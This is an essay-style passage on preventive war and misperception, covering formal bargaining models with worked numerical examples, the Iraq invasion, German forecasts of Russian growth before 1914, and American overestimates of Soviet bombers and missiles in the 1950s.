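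Hidden growth does not always make war more likely. If A put g at only 0.2, it would not attack even a fast-growing B, so secrecy would prevent a war that a fully informed A would have started. When A is more suspicious, secrecy causes wars against slow growers that a better-informed A would have avoided.

A's calculation would be the same if B did not know its own growth rate either, since A would still compare the value of war with the average value of waiting. But B's knowledge affects whether the mistake could be corrected. If B knows that its growth is slow, it could in principle show this by letting A inspect its factories. If the growth depends on research that might fail, B may have nothing to reveal. A refusal to allow inspections is only weak evidence of fast growth, because openness has other drawbacks.

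### Appeasement under uncertainty

A rising state's future demands also depend on its aims. If a fast-growing B could take 0.7 of the good in the second period but would be content with 0.4, peace would be worth 1.6 to A, and A would have no reason to attack. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studied a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's aims are limited. The declining state would rather appease a state with limited aims than fight it, but it would rather fight a state with unlimited aims, and do so soon, because its own power is falling. If it waits to find out which kind of state it faces, it may have to fight later on worse terms.

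Powell had Britain in the 1930s in mind. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official in the British Foreign Office, was willing to believe that absorbing Austria and the Sudeten Germans might be only the first step in an eastward expansion, but he thought this was not certain and warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made a series of growing concessions, which Powell describes as a form of screening. One of these concessions would have satisfied a Germany with modest aims, so the British learned something about their opponent from its continued demands.

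After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British grew more confident that they could not satisfy him on terms they would accept. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it learned more. Its earlier uncertainty had probably delayed the war. This is hard to reconcile with explanations of war based only on private information, in which better information would have led to peace. Germany was uncertain too, and had some reason to think that Britain would back down over Poland as it had over Czechoslovakia. Powell accepts that Germany's uncertainty could explain much of what happened in 1939. He finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive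 and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way, since by then there was little doubt that Britain would stand firm.

Private information may explain how a long war began, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the war continued. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and resolve. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, according to figures from Fearon that Powell cites.

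Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can lead to war. Deterring an attack can require a large army year after year, and a state may prefer to fight a war that might remove the threat rather than pay for that army indefinitely. This can happen without uncertainty or a growing rival.

### Weapons with an uncertain arrival date

In June 1946, President Truman wrote a note to himself that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". The United States was the only nuclear power, and Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. The United States did nothing to stop the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb three years later.

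In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) offer an explanation based on when the Soviet Union was expected to get the bomb. Earlier models had treated power shifts as certain and perfectly foreseen. In Bas and Coe's model, a state has some probability of acquiring a new weapon in each period, so its rival has to act on what it expects to happen. Governments may therefore attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or wait when a large shift is about to occur.

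In the two-period example, suppose that a new weapon would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4, but that B may not finish it before the second period. If λ is the probability that B finishes in time, waiting is worth 1.7 − 0.4λ to A on average. Attacking is worth 1.5, so A attacks only if λ is above one half. If A believes λ is 0.2, it expects 1.62 from waiting and does not attack. If B does finish the weapon in time, A ends up with 1.3, less than the value of attacking.

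Bas and Coe think this sort of calculation partly explains American restraint, because American leaders mistakenly expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to copy the bomb. Others emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war, or that its leaders had moral objections to starting one. These explanations are compatible, and Bas and Coe claim only "some evidence" for theirs. If they are right, the error helped to keep the peace, since a correct forecast of the Soviet test would have strengthened the case for attacking.

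In their model, the risk of war depends on more than the probability of a shift. If one side already has the weapon, war is more likely when the expected shift is large and likely to last. A lead that the other side will soon regain gives less reason to fight. War can also break out before either side has the weapon, particularly if one is more likely to get it first. The fear of a later war makes an early one more attractive, presumably because states gain less from keeping the peace now if they will probably have to fight anyway. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only a bad peace. This is because his model allows power to shift in only one direction, while a new weapon may reach either side.

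Bas and Coe's earliest case is the Musket Wars among Maori tribes in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Tribes obtained muskets from European ships, and nobody could predict where the next ship would land. Tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave those that had none. Bas and Coe see a preventive motive in these attacks, since a neighbour without muskets might soon get them. Conquest and plunder would also explain the attacks, so the case alone does not establish a preventive motive. Bas and Coe also argue that Israel's nuclear programme gave Egypt a preventive motive in 1967, in line with some recent historical work on the Six-Day War that they call controversial.

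The model leaves out arms control and treats the weapon's arrival as a chance event that neither state can influence. Bas and Coe defend this by arguing that the tribes, the Americans and the Egyptians could not monitor their rivals well enough to enforce an agreement.

A later model, presented in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), lets one state invest in a nuclear programme while its rival watches with imperfect information. If the two sides do not agree to a deal that stops the programme, the rival waits until it thinks a bomb is imminent and then attacks. Much depends on luck, because the programme may advance at any time and the rival may be slow to notice. A rival that notices too late faces a new nuclear power, while one that wrongly concludes that a bomb is near may start what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war. Short of either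 outcome, the model also produces crises over programmes that the rival suspects are further along than they are.

In this model, A benefits from waiting because it can still attack later if the danger grows. A government can leave an early programme alone if it expects to detect the last steps towards a bomb, but otherwise it has to act sooner, on weaker evidence.

### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, such as building a bomb. Governments choose whether to make these investments, whereas economic growth happens whether or not they want to frighten their neighbours. A state that is thinking about arming can therefore ask whether doing so would provoke an attack. Their conclusions are easiest to follow in a small game with invented numbers.

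B decides in the first period whether to arm, at a cost of 0.1. If it arms, A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the second period. If it does not, the chance stays at 0.8. A decides whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. If A waits, it gets 0.9 of the good in the first period and its war value in the second. The payoffs over both periods are:

| | A attacks | A waits |
|---|---|---|
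| B arms | A 1.5, B 0.2 | A 1.2, B 0.7 |
| B does not arm | A 1.5, B 0.3 | A 1.6, B 0.4 |

If A can see whether B arms, it will attack an armed B, because attacking gives A 1.5 and peace gives it only 1.2. It will leave an unarmed B alone, because peace then gives it 1.6. B knows this and does not arm, since arming would give it 0.2 instead of 0.4. The threat of preventive war thus prevents the shift without a war. Debs and Monteiro found that peace always prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent. This may be one reason statistical studies find so few wars after large shifts, since the shifts most likely to provoke an attack may never begin.

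If A cannot see what B does, this peace breaks down. If A trusted B and always waited, B would arm, because it could present its new strength as a *fait accompli* and get 0.7 instead of 0.4. But if B always armed, A would always attack, and B would have been better off without the weapons. In the only stable outcome, neither can predict what the other will do. In this example, B arms one time in four and A attacks three times in four. A then expects 1.5 whether it attacks or waits, and B expects 0.325 whether it arms or not.

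A attacks without any evidence that B has armed, because B might have done so in secret. In three quarters of these wars, B has not armed.

Imperfect detection can prevent this. If A had at least a 60 per cent chance of discovering that B was arming, and attacked only after discovering it, B would no longer find arming worth the risk. A could then safely wait while it found no evidence. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, A would still have to attack on suspicion, but when it found no evidence it would attack 60 per cent of the time rather than 75 per cent.

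Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result is that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Suppose that better aircraft raise the value to A of attacking in the first period from 1.5 to 1.55. A now needs less suspicion to justify an attack, so B can arm only one time in eight without making an attack certain. The more effective threat therefore deters more arming, but A cannot see whether B has armed, and it still attacks three times in four because B would arm more if A attacked less often. As a result, the proportion of attacks that hit an unarmed B rises from 75 per cent to nearly 88 per cent.

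Real governments do not attack three quarters of the rivals they suspect. The rate is that high in this example because B gains a great deal from arming and A loses little by attacking. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. It implies that very powerful states may be the most likely to attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, since they have the least to fear from a war.

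Bas and Coe doubted that secrecy about the existence of a programme was the main problem in the cases they studied. The United States knew about the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt knew about Israel's, long before either succeeded. The important unknown was how far each programme had got. A state that knows its rival is trying to build a weapon may attack too early or too late, but its target is at least arming. A state that is unsure whether a programme exists may attack a rival that has none.

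### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrated their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States justified the invasion largely on the ground that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The case fits the model. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, and many of its leaders expected a quick and easy victory, so even a modest probability of an Iraqi bomb might have seemed enough to justify war. Iraq also could not make its denials believable. Before 1991 it had denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but after the Gulf War of that year inspectors discovered that it had secretly run a large one. Iraq would have made the same denials in 2003 if it had been hiding weapons.

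The timing fits less well. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement, on Iraq's weapons. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme but would probably need until 2007 to 2009 to make a bomb, unless it obtained the nuclear material abroad. By the logic of Bas and Coe's later model, that delay was a reason to wait. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March 2003 the nuclear inspectors had reported no sign of a revived programme. A government whose main problem was a lack of information should have wanted the inspections to continue.

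Iraq had let the inspectors back in only because an invasion force was gathering, and the force could not stay in the Gulf indefinitely. Inspectors had missed Iraq's earlier programme, so their failure to find anything did not prove there was nothing to find. These points make an early attack easier to understand, but they do not show that the American government weighed the new evidence carefully and still judged the risk too high.

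The political scientist David Lake, responding to an article by Debs and Monteiro on the Iraq War, thought that bias and domestic politics mattered more than the strategic problem. On this view, American leaders were too quick to accept evidence of Iraqi weapons, or wanted war for reasons that did not depend on the evidence. The expectation of a cheap victory supports Lake's view. The occupation lasted more than eight years and was enormously expensive, and Debs and Monteiro's model does not explain why officials so badly underestimated the cost.

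The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a single case. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A's suspicions are correct on average. When A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is arming, B arms one time in four, so an attack on an unarmed state is bad luck rather than bad judgement. A biased government would attack the same unarmed state, but it would also make such mistakes more often than its evidence justified. Iraq's lack of weapons is consistent with both explanations. The handling of the inspections and of the likely costs seems to favour Lake's explanation, though the strategic problem was real and an unbiased government would have faced it too. The model does not explain how governments arrive at unreasonable suspicions.

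## Misjudging a rival's growth

In the earlier example of hidden growth, state A attacks if it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that state B is growing fast. If A puts the chance at 40 per cent when its evidence supports only 10 per cent, the error causes the war. To tell such an error from bad luck, a researcher has to know both what A believed and what its evidence supported.

### What counts as a misperception

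Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, used "misperception" broadly to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how other states will react. He pointed out that scholars can judge a belief by whether it proved true or by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time, and that these two standards often lead to different conclusions. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could. He was right, and most of the military officials he argued with were wrong. Vansittart's explanation was that he knew the Germans better, but Jervis was not sure that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence.

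A sound forecast can also fail. If an analyst gives a rival a nine in ten chance of finishing a railway by a certain date and the rival misses it, the estimate may still have been right, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. A long series of similar forecasts would show whether the analyst's estimates were sound, but governments rarely face the same situation often enough to build one.

According to Knowledge Should Be Free's (2021) reading notes on his 1983 article, Levy preferred to ask only whether a belief was correct. He set a stricter test for estimates of the military balance because luck affects the results of wars. To count as a misjudgment, such an estimate must be wrong, and there must also be evidence that leaders ignored the uncertainties, that psychological, institutional or cultural factors distorted the estimate, or that the error was too large for chance to explain.

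Losing a war is weak evidence of a misperception. J. David Singer and Melvin Small counted the interstate wars since 1816 and found that the states that started them lost 30 to 35 per cent of the time, a figure Levy cites in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983). Some of those states may have judged their chances correctly. As Jervis explains, a government may accept poor odds if it expects the alternative to be worse.

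Levy excluded wrong expectations about the future from his definition of misperception, though he thought they could be important in their own right. The exclusion has some logic, since nobody can misperceive an army that does not exist yet. But how a state's capabilities will change depends partly on present facts, such as whether its parliament has voted money for new regiments, and a rival government can be wrong about those. Jervis's broader usage is more convenient for studying preventive war because the beliefs that matter there are usually forecasts.

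Forecasts of a rival's growth are unusually hard to check afterwards. A war provides a crude test of estimates of present strength, but a state that attacks to stop its rival's growth prevents anyone from finding out how far the rival would have grown.

### Four errors and their effects

The two earlier examples show what happens when A is confident but wrong about B. A should demand 0.8 of the disputed good from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong B. It should attack a B whose growth will cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4, but not one whose growth will cut it only to 0.7. The results for the growth example cover both periods.

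| A's error | What A does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates B's present strength | Demands only 0.5 from a weak B | Peace, but 0.5 instead of 0.8 |
| Underrates B's present strength | Demands 0.8 from a strong B | War, worth 0.3 instead of 0.5 |
| Overrates B's growth | Attacks a slow grower | Preventive war, worth 1.5 instead of 1.6 |
| Underrates B's growth | Leaves a fast grower alone | Peace for now, worth 1.3 instead of 1.5, with A unprepared for the shift |

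A goes to war immediately if it underestimates B's current strength or overestimates B's growth. A government therefore cannot make itself safe by rounding every estimate up, because a high estimate of a rival's growth encourages war, even though a high estimate of its current strength discourages it.

A state that underrates its rival's present strength can start a preventive war even if it forecasts the rival's future strength correctly. Suppose that A's true chance of winning now is 0.6 and that B's growth will reduce it to 0.4. War now is worth 1.1 to A and waiting is worth 1.3, so A should wait. But if A mistakenly puts its present chance at 0.8, it values war now at 1.5 and attacks. Jervis suspected that confidence about the present and pessimism about the future may be psychologically linked. Leaders who expect their position to deteriorate may exaggerate their chances of winning now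 because they do not want to believe that their problem has no solution.

When A underrates B's growth, the mistake can lead to war in the second period. If A still thinks then that it would win with probability 0.7, it will accept no less than 0.6 of the good. A B that has grown fast will concede at most 0.5, so they fight. Because A missed the shift, it now underrates B's present strength. A cannot arm between periods in the model, but a real government that missed its rival's growth would probably also have built too few forces.

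The models leave out arms races for the same reason. In them, a frightened A can only concede or attack, but real governments often respond to fear by arming. Levy describes how a state that overrates its rival's hostility may build up its forces and provoke a rival that had no aggressive plans. If B then arms in reply, A's forecast comes true even though it was unfounded when A made it, and a historian who looks only at the final force levels may credit A with foresight. Levy therefore wanted scholars to establish when a belief was held and judge its accuracy at that time. But rising hostility does not prove that the original fear was false. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose growing hostility mostly revealed an existing conflict over China.

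The peaceful result in the table's first row is less secure than it appears there. According to Knowledge Should Be Free, Levy noted that a state that overrates its rival may become so conciliatory that the rival doubts its willingness to fight and pushes harder.

### Where forecasts of growth go wrong

The simplest way to forecast a rival's growth is to extend its recent trend in a straight line. This works badly for a country recovering from a defeat, which may grow quickly while it replaces lost equipment and then slow down. If an army recovers from 60 to 90 per cent of its old strength in six years, the same rate would take it to 120 per cent in another six, but the recovery is poor evidence that the state can afford a stronger army than it had before. A straight-line forecast can also miss growth. For example, nobody could have predicted the date of the first Soviet nuclear test by extrapolating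 from Soviet tank production.

Analysts often see a new weapon at a parade or on a test range long before they can count how many the rival is making. A prototype shows that a design works, but how many enter service depends on factories, materials, trained crews and money, and on whether the government still wants the weapon once it has something better in development. American overestimates of Soviet bombers in the 1950s came partly from assuming that a new bomber, once seen, would be built in large numbers. Orders and laws can also mislead analysts, since a parliament can authorise a regiment years before the army has trained it.

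Worst-case planning is reasonable for an officer who has to be ready for anything, but it can mislead others who use the result as a forecast. Suppose a rival can reach its maximum output only if its steel supply, factory space, workforce and budget all turn out well, and each has an independent one in five chance of doing so. The chance that all four do is 1 in 625.

A common defence of worst-case planning, that at worst it wastes money, leaves out the possibility that the rival will respond to an arms build-up. Jervis quotes Richard Perle, then a Senate aide and later an assistant secretary of defense, as saying that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money.

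When evidence is missing, analysts may assume that a rival would act as they would. If state A would use a new factory to build 500 tanks, it may expect 500 from a similar factory in state B, although B may be short of engines or prefer to build tractors. Governments also tend to assume that a rival sees them as they see themselves. In 1950, as American troops approached the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was not a threat to them.

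The armed services have a stake in their estimates of a rival's strength, which can lead them to exaggerate or understate it. An air force that wants more aircraft has a reason to find that the enemy is building them. A general staff that wants an early war has a reason to judge the enemy still weak. In Vansittart's dispute with the military departments, they were less alarmed than he was.

### Germany and Russia before 1914

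German leaders made all these judgments about Russia in the years before the First World War. They thought little of Russia's existing forces. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and suffered a revolution, and 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* dates two waves of reform in its army to 1905–1908 and 1909–1912. *The Perception of Power* (1987), by the political scientist William Wohlforth, examines how the European powers judged Russia. His account of the German side, reprinted in Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), begins with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–1909, when officials in Berlin believed that no rational Russian would risk a war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that such favourable conditions for war were unlikely to return.

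In 1912 the German embassy in St Petersburg, the foreign minister, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the kaiser all still thought Russia too weak to act. In October 1913 the kaiser said that Russia would not worry him for six years, because an informant had heard the tsar say that war was impossible before then.

Russia was rearming, however. Each corps of its active army was due to have two batteries of modern 12 cm howitzers by the spring of 1911, according to Roads to the Great War's *Tsar Nicholas II Inspecting Pilot Candidates for the Expanding Imperial Air Service* (2025). Another 180 heavier howitzers, on order for 1912, would give Russia something close to the heavy field artillery that was one of Germany's main advantages. Good harvests had also produced Russia's first budget surplus in many years.

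In 1914 Russia adopted the four-year "Great Programme", which would enlarge its peacetime army by nearly 40 per cent, or close to half a million men. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the frontier faster. The railways mattered as much as the men, because Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could deploy its full strength. Even without the new forces, Russia would start a war with at least twice as many troops as its opponents in the east, according to Weapons and Warfare's *German 1914 Evaluation of Russian Training*.

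Most German officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army in 1914, but Moltke and other military leaders grew more pessimistic about the future. In May, Moltke told Jagow, the secretary of state, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could then cope with its enemies. He said Germany was still more or less a match for them and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in an extract in Schools History's *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)*, recounts that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since "in a few years the Russians would be here anyway". Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, lists the growth of Russian power among the fears that made Bethmann Hollweg willing to take a "calculated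 risk" in July 1914.

The forecast of when Russia would be ready seems to have been reasonable. Wohlforth cites a remark by Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, that even with French support Russia would be clearly inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or perhaps 1918, which is close to Moltke's date. The low opinion of Russia's existing army was also partly right. Germany destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in August 1914, but the Russians had invaded East Prussia sooner than German planners expected, and they soon heavily defeated the Austrians in Galicia.

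German leaders had less evidence about what Russia's growth would mean. The tsar's remark ruled out a war for six years but did not commit Russia to one afterwards. In his comment about the trees, Bethmann Hollweg assumed that a stronger Russia would invade. He may have been projecting on to Russia his own government's thinking about favourable moments for war. Moltke also seems to have given little weight in his forecast to what Germany could do in response, although Germany had enlarged its own army in 1912 and 1913. Jervis adds that the fear of decline rested partly on a mistaken belief in the power of the offensive. A larger Russian army was less dangerous to a well-entrenched defender than German officers supposed.

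Of the general sources of error, treating a plan as a finished product fits Moltke best. The Great Programme was real, but Russia still had to pay for it, recruit the men and avoid another revolution. Straight-line extrapolation explains less, because Moltke was working from a programme with a completion date. The general staff's interests alone also explain little, since civilians shared its contempt for Russia in 1912 and Bethmann Hollweg shared its fear in 1914. Nobody can say whether Russia would have completed the programme in peacetime, and the revolution of 1917 doesn't settle the question because it came after almost three years of war.

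The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war, but he finds many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF review. If leaders in both alliances believed their chances of winning would fall over time, at least one side had misread the trend, because one side's chances can fall only if the other's rise.

Wohlforth's evidence also raises doubts about statistical studies of power and war. The standard data give Russia about 18 per cent of world power before 1914. Wohlforth suggested that 10 per cent, with the difference going to Germany, would be closer to what leaders believed, though he admitted that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary. Singer and two co-authors had found in 1972 that an even distribution of power went with peace in the nineteenth century but with war in the twentieth. With Russia at 10 per cent, their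 index of concentration for the First World War rises from 0.208, nearly its lowest value, to 0.244, close to the average of 0.250, which greatly weakens the result for the twentieth century. The standard data also get the trend wrong, showing the powers in balance in 1905 and the balance tilting towards Russia and its partners by 1910. Leaders at the time thought the balance was most upset in 1905, after Russia's defeat, and had only begun to recover by 1910. *The Missing Link* responds to this kind of problem by transforming the raw data into scores meant to follow German perceptions between 1871 and 1914.

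### Whether bias matters once information is private

A rationalist can accept that governments make these errors and still doubt that bias explains many wars, since even a careful government can misjudge a rival's hidden strength or growth. Jervis describes a historian's claim that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet in the 1870s. But if the British could have read the telegrams, the tsar could have used them to deceive, so the British would have had reason not to believe them.

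Correcting a false belief may also not change whether states fight. Arthur Stein argued in 1982 that misperception creates conflict only in a narrow range of situations. Jervis thought that Germany would probably have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known that Britain would join France and Russia. Levy replied to Stein in a note to *Misperception and the Causes of War* that the situations in which misperception matters could be narrowly defined and still occur often. This is a fair point, but it is not evidence that they do occur often.

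Some false beliefs persist even when evidence against them is available, and private information cannot explain why a government ignores what it can see. Jervis thought states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts such as new deployments attract more attention than restraint. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw a threatening motive even in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s. In 1988, Jervis noted that few American officials or analysts had commented on the absence of a Soviet strategic build-up over the previous few years. That absence was evidence about the growth of Soviet power as well as Soviet intentions.

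None of these examples is conclusive, because a government may reasonably discount good news that its rival could have staged. But it should be equally cautious about boasts, since a weak state has a reason to exaggerate. If a government believes its rival's threats but dismisses the rival's restraint, and has no reason for treating them differently, bias is the more likely explanation.

Private information explains little of Germany's fear of Russian growth, because the Great Programme and the French loans were hardly secret. Germany in 1914 was more like a state that foresees its own decline, though it somewhat exaggerated the consequences. Jervis thought it mattered more that all the participants mistakenly expected a short war. He believed they would probably have held back if they had known it would last four years. In the growth example, if war cost A more than 0.6 instead of 0.1, it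 would be worth less to A than the first period of peace alone. No government was hiding the length of the war from the others, so private information did not cause this mistake. Bias may not have caused it either, since Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 had both been short.

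## The bomber gap and the missile gap: estimates and actual numbers

American forecasts of Soviet power in the 1950s are easier to check than Moltke's forecast of Russian growth, because no war between the United States and the Soviet Union interrupted the Soviet build-up. US intelligence agencies first predicted a large fleet of Soviet heavy bombers, and then a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. These forecasts implied Soviet leads, known as the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", neither of which existed. In February 1960, for example, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four.

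### The Moscow air displays

In early 1955 American officials thought the Soviet Union had not yet begun series production of its new four-engined jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison. They expected about 50 to be in service by mid-1957. Then observers in Moscow saw as many as ten flying in formation at rehearsals for the May Day parade, where only one had appeared the year before. According to notes for a National Security Council briefing on 27 April, in the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), the Soviet programme was well ahead of the earlier estimate.

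A bigger surprise came on 13 July, Soviet Aviation Day. American air attachés counted ten Bisons, then another nine, then nine more. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed, so they inferred from the 28 aircraft that there were about 56 in all. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes this reaction in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap. Kaplan also writes that attachés saw at least twelve Bisons at a rehearsal in April 1954. He probably dates this a year too early, since ten aircraft would not have surprised anyone in April 1955 if a dozen had flown the year before.

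According to Kaplan, nobody ever confirmed the popular story that the July display was a trick in which the same bombers circled out of sight and flew past again. Kaplan says only that some intelligence analysts speculated years later that the planes had gone round twice. Arms Control Wonk (2012) has the same ten aircraft flying over the reviewing stand six times, which would have looked like 60 bombers, but the attachés reported 28. Formations of ten, nine and nine would fit ten aircraft that passed three times and lost one after the first pass, but they would fit 28 separate aircraft equally well. CIA analysts who doubted the Air Force's figures at the time suggested instead that the Soviets might have flown every Bison they owned.

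### From floor space to 500 bombers

The displays affected the forecasts less than the story suggests, because they seemed to confirm a calculation that the Air Force was making from other evidence.

A single factory, at Fili in Moscow, built all the Bison bombers. Americans could not enter it, but they could watch new bombers take off for a nearby air base and not come back. Air Force analysts worked out the factory's floor space from photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War, and attachés reported any extensions. The analysts then calculated how many bombers the factory could build if it used the space efficiently. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its output would rise along a "learning curve" as in American aircraft factories, and that the Soviets would open a second factory once the first had reached its peak. These assumptions led to an estimate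 of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

To predict what the Soviets would build from what they could build, the analysts relied on a belief about Soviet aims. American studies had found that the Soviet Union would need around 500 intercontinental bombers to attack a wide range of military bases and cities in the United States, and the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted that ability. The estimated capacity and the assumed requirement were the same number, so each made the other look more convincing, although neither was evidence that the Soviets had ordered 500 bombers.

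According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), analysts in 1955 forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. Kaplan writes that the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) forecast 500 in four or five years, and that the Air Force's highest forecast was 600 to 800 Bisons.

### Tail numbers and the first U-2 photographs

Analysing foreign armed forces was the job of the American armed services, not the CIA. But CIA economists under Edward Proctor were estimating Soviet military spending, so they could ask for data on bombers. They knew from other industries how to read Soviet factory markings. In the attachés' photographs they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force forecast assumed that the Fili plant built Bisons in batches of ten, but the markings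 suggested batches of five, which meant about half the output.

The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If the factory built in tens, each aircraft that an attaché happened to photograph had an even chance of a last digit between 0 and 4. Five photographs would all show low digits by luck one time in 32, and ten photographs about one time in a thousand. The objection was reasonable for a handful of aircraft but not for many more. Proctor's analysts also had other markings that showed when each bomber was built. The aircraft ending in 24 and 31 were built about as far apart in time as those ending in 22 and 24, so the factory had too little time to build the missing ones between 24 and 31.

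The CIA's high-altitude U-2 reconnaissance aircraft began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and photographed its bomber bases. That November the CIA started issuing lower figures for Bison production without saying where they came from. Weapons and Warfare puts the new estimate at 125 advanced bombers instead of 700. The 125 was an American estimate, not a Soviet production record, and the 700 was probably a forecast for later years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but no fleet of 500 or more ever appeared. The photographs showed how many aircraft were at the bases the U-2 had reached, and the tail numbers showed how fast the factory was building more.

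The Air Force did not give way, and Kaplan says the two sides were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The agencies then dropped the large bomber forecasts, but they still believed that the Soviets wanted a force big enough to cripple the United States and decided that it would consist of missiles. Kaplan claims that the Air Force changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and left the number at 500.

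### Seven forecasts of Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957. The table gives the main American forecasts of the next four years. The right-hand column shows the CIA's final estimate of the number of working launchers, made later in the 1960s after it had studied the whole Soviet programme. Parkinson and Potter report these estimates in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history.

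| Issued | Forecast | Launchers later established |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 in a crash programme | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| December 1957 (SNIE 11-10-57) | First missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 4 in mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| August 1958 (NIE 11-5-58) | 100 missiles in 1959 or 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
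| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 250–350 in mid-1962, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4, 4, 38 and 91 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | 400 missiles in mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961, 100–200 in mid-1962, 150–300 in mid-1963 | 4, 38 and 91 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

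Until 1960 the analysts mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets could have. In February 1960 they first forecast how many the Soviets would probably have on launchers, which was a better measure because missiles in storage could not be used in a surprise attack. The change also lowered the figures a little. For mid-1961, the February estimate was 175 to 270 missiles but only 140 to 200 launchers.

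The agencies did not agree among themselves. The Air Force dissented from all four of the later estimates, and its forecasts for mid-1963 were always the highest:

| Issued | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |

Army and Navy intelligence expected 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963 in both 1960 estimates, and 100 to 200 launchers in the June 1961 estimate. Their forecasts were the closest to the true figure of 91 until September 1961, when the main forecast included it. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The agencies could not agree on its main figure, so Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, chose 400 himself.

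### Many tests and no launch sites

American analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests. Radar and other sensors picked up the flights, and analysts could work out a missile's size, range and warhead weight from the signals. They knew far less about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the NIEs, drafted a briefing note saying that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too important to leave them out. CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes his draft.

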